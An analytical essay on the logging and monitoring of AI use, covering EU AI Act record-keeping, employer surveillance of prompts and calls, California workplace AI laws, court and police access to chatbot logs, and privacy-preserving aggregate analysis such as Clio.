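The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that employers use to make decisions about staff. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain, but for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, they must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

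The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* sets out the supplier's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the user organisation's. If a worker learns after eight months that software marked her down, her employer may already have lawfully deleted the logs.

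Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. It must also appoint competent people to oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that these overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

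These articles don't entitle workers to a copy of the logs or stop an employer from using them for other purposes. General EU data protection law partly fills both gaps, because people can request data about themselves and companies may not reuse personal data for an incompatible purpose. How much this helps depends on how broadly the employer first described its purpose.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the law firm Cooley. Suppliers can keep selling a model without taking on the new duties if it was lawfully on the market before the deadline and its design doesn't materially change. Some employers could therefore use exempt systems for years.

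### Prompts that compliance staff can search

An AI assistant that helps staff write emails usually isn't high-risk under the Act, but employers can still keep records of its use, and vendors make this easy. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) cites documentation that Microsoft audits every interaction with its Copilot assistant. Microsoft also copies prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. OpenAI's business documentation describes similar logs of prompts and agents' responses.

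Microsoft's Communication Compliance tool can scan employees' exchanges with AI systems for harassment, threats and leaks of confidential information. Microsoft says the tool covers Copilot in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and the company has extended it to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses. By default, the tool replaces usernames with pseudonyms. An administrator has to authorise each investigator, and the tool keeps audit logs. These measures protect employees well from nosy colleagues, but they do less to restrain the employer, which appoints the administrator.

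Microsoft's *Configure Communication Compliance Policy for Copilot Interactions* rates the effect on users as low because the monitoring is "transparent to users" and compliance teams review only flagged exchanges. In computing, "transparent" often means unnoticed by users. If it means that here, it is nearly the opposite of what people want when they ask for transparency.

A manager who uses such a log against an employee has redirected it only if the employer introduced it for a different purpose. Communication Compliance is openly meant to detect staff misconduct, so using it to discipline someone for harassment is ordinary workplace surveillance. An employer would be redirecting a log if it told staff that it kept prompts to check the AI on their behalf, then searched them for people thinking of joining a union. Carriers' use of truck logs raised much the same problem.

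On 30 September 2026 Illingworth wrote that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone over what they typed into a workplace AI tool. No public case seems to contradict this. But disciplinary hearings are usually private, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that employers never do this.

Employers have punished people over other stored text. After a single report of misuse at its contact centre in Dundee, BT searched three months of Teams messages and dismissed two employees for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had approached the case with "a completely closed mind". There is no obvious reason why an employer would treat stored prompts differently.

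### AI that grades staff

Much of the AI monitoring now causing arguments at work was never an oversight tool. *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) reports on internal documents suggesting that Amazon collects hundreds of data points for a model of union activity. The model doesn't meet the purpose condition for capture because nobody introduced it to protect workers from Amazon, though it may be more alarming than anything in a prompt log. The same is true of the monitoring in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), where an employer timed a pharmacist's appointments and questioned why she took so long with patients.

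*Bossware Comes to California*, published in October 2026 by a coalition of research and labour organisations, collects first-hand accounts from 25 workers in industries from healthcare to software. Lansing (2026) reports in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* that the collection names dozens of monitoring platforms and includes workers who lost their jobs without knowing whom they could appeal to. Twenty-five accounts can't establish how common such cases are, but they support the coalition's demand that workers be able to see and correct their data, since workers can hardly dispute a score they can't see.

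Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises people on wills and probate, is harder to classify. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the firm's system, built on OpenAI's technology, assesses more than 50 aspects of each phone call and gives managers pass and fail scores. A whistleblower called it "oppressive and dystopian". Co-op replied that reviewing every call keeps standards high and helps it coach staff and meet its regulator's requirements, and that it had received no formal complaints.

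Co-op's argument has some force, because a supervisor who samples a few calls could easily miss bad advice to a bereaved client. The lack of complaints is less convincing, because the system had been running for only a couple of months, and the employee who objected did so anonymously. According to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), *The Guardian* also reported that Co-op uses the data partly to find ways to increase sales. Scoring calls to protect clients and then using the scores to press those clients to buy more would come close to capture, though there is no evidence that Co-op has done this.

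In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) found that 81.3% of the people they surveyed in British telecoms and finance call centres faced constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotion in a call. Union representatives said these ratings could change variable pay by up to 40%. The ability to challenge a score seems to matter a lot to workers, who felt less negative about the tools where they could contest scores and managers could correct the AI's mistakes. Employers often consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the tools. The EU's duty to inform workers would allow that too, as long as employers told them before switching the system on.

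California went further on 30 September 2026, when its governor signed four laws on AI at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, another generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms, and a third adds information about AI to layoff notices. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (*California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, 2026) that there had been "literally no rules of the road" for employers' electronic monitoring before then.

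The fourth law, SB 947, bars employers from July 2027 from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employee can request a description of the data behind it. The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) were stronger. One would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data and let them sue for damages. The final version leaves enforcement to public officials, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The employer writes the description, so it is a poor substitute for the data itself.

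None of the four laws seems to stop a manager from personally reading an employee's prompts and firing the employee over what they contain. An Australian proposal could cover that. Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026) describes a University of Technology Sydney report that proposes requiring all workplace monitoring to be "fair and reasonable" and letting employees take complaints to the country's workplace tribunal.

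### ChatGPT logs in court

Chat logs can also be evidence against the developer. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This included conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order stopped applying to new chats that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

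OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The objection served its interests, since the logs might have helped the newspaper win, but it was also sound, because millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit had deleted chats and reasonably expected the company to erase them. The newspaper had reason to worry that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be especially likely to delete the evidence. A random sample of all chats, taken before any deletion, would have addressed that worry while keeping far less data.

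Police can also obtain chats with a warrant. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known American warrant for OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. An undercover agent was investigating a child abuse website, and a suspect had mentioned some harmless ChatGPT prompts. Few people would object to that use, but it shows that a prompt can be useful to an investigator without containing anything incriminating.

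### When should a developer call the police?

An AI developer can report a user to the police without waiting for a warrant. In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers look at conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and can ban their accounts. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company may report it to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to respect users' privacy.

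A case in Canada is a strong argument for referral to the police. OpenAI banned a user's account in June 2025 after its systems flagged chats about violence. Staff discussed alerting the police, but the company concluded that the chats did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had information that the police lacked, though nobody can know whether alerting them would have prevented the killings. The company later widened its criteria for referral.

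One argument against reporting chatbot users to the police is that many of those reported would not be planning an attack. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning one. An automated filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 10,000 people. Even if human reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep every real one, the police will receive 190 names, 100 of them belonging to people who were writing a thriller, venting or unwell.

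A police visit can harm those 100 people. New York officers killed Miguel Richards after a landlord asked them to check on him. Users who expect such a visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it can't persuade them to get help.

On balance, referring a user to the police seems right when there is a specific victim or plan, and wrong as a general response to disturbing conversation. Developers may refer users too readily, because a company that misses a killer faces lawsuits and a scandal, while one that sends officers to an innocent user's home may never hear about it again. Excessive caution would be easier to see if companies published how many users they refer and how many of those cases the police considered credible.

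### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed person similarly protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose behaviour they did not understand.

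In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car filmed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down instead of at the road. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The board blamed both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's poor safety practices, including weak supervision of drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

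Vasquez was looking away, so the blame was partly deserved. But people's attention predictably drifts when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and the video showed the driver's lapse much more vividly than the decisions that had made a lapse likely.

Approval logs could have the same effect in offices. Suppose an employee has two hours a day to approve 400 actions by an AI agent, which leaves 18 seconds for each. One of the actions deletes a customer's records. The log shows the employee's name, the time and a click on "approve". Unless somebody also recorded the workload, the company can truthfully tell the customer that a human authorised the deletion. This would shield the company at the expense of both the employee and the customer.

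Even experienced software developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 of them described aiming for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Most worked at one large technology company, so habits elsewhere may differ, but people with less expertise would probably find supervising agents harder.

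The EU's rules could make this problem better or worse. They require overseers to have training, authority and a way to stop the system, which should leave fewer of them with responsibility but no control. But Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs for biometric identification to name the people who verified a match, and doesn't require them to record how long those people had to do it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more generally that technical logs miss many failures of delegation and oversight between people and AI. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that responsibility for reducing automation bias is split unevenly between suppliers and deployers.

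A fairer log would record what the approving clerk saw on the screen, how many requests were waiting and whether she could realistically have rejected one. But if the log is detailed enough to defend her, her manager can also use it to see how long she looks at each screen. The employer would therefore have to be barred from opening those details except to investigate a particular incident, and the clerk would need her own copy.

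### Clio and reporting in aggregate

Another way to protect users is to let people study the logs without reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in a 2024 paper, does this for conversations with Claude. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and the system groups similar conversations. Another model then writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small and arranges the rest so that analysts can browse from broad subjects to narrow ones. An analyst might learn that many people want help with rent disputes without learning who they are.

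Clio limits what analysts see, which is an improvement on letting staff browse chats, and it can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic used it to find and remove a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. But removing the accounts required a way to trace a pattern back to them. The company also still holds the conversations and could hand them over under a court order.

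Discarding small groups protects individuals but hides rare events. One user planning an attack will never form a group, so a developer that wants to catch that person still needs to monitor individual chats. Outsiders can't check the published summaries against the conversations, and the company decides which ones to publish.

Aggregation protects people least when the group is small. Suppose an employer's version of Clio displays any topic that at least ten people have raised. In a department of 12, a manager who sees the topic "applying for other jobs" knows that almost everyone wants to leave, and can punish the whole department without identifying anyone. Raising the threshold or combining departments would help, but would also make the report less useful for finding where an AI system is failing.

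Keeping no logs would solve the privacy problem, and some business customers already arrange for developers not to retain their data. But without logs, there would be no record for tracing a failure or answering a false accusation. For agents that can do serious damage, a better compromise is probably to keep detailed logs for a limited time, encrypted so that the employer can't open them alone. The employer and a workers' representative could each hold half of the key and combine the halves when someone reports a specific incident.
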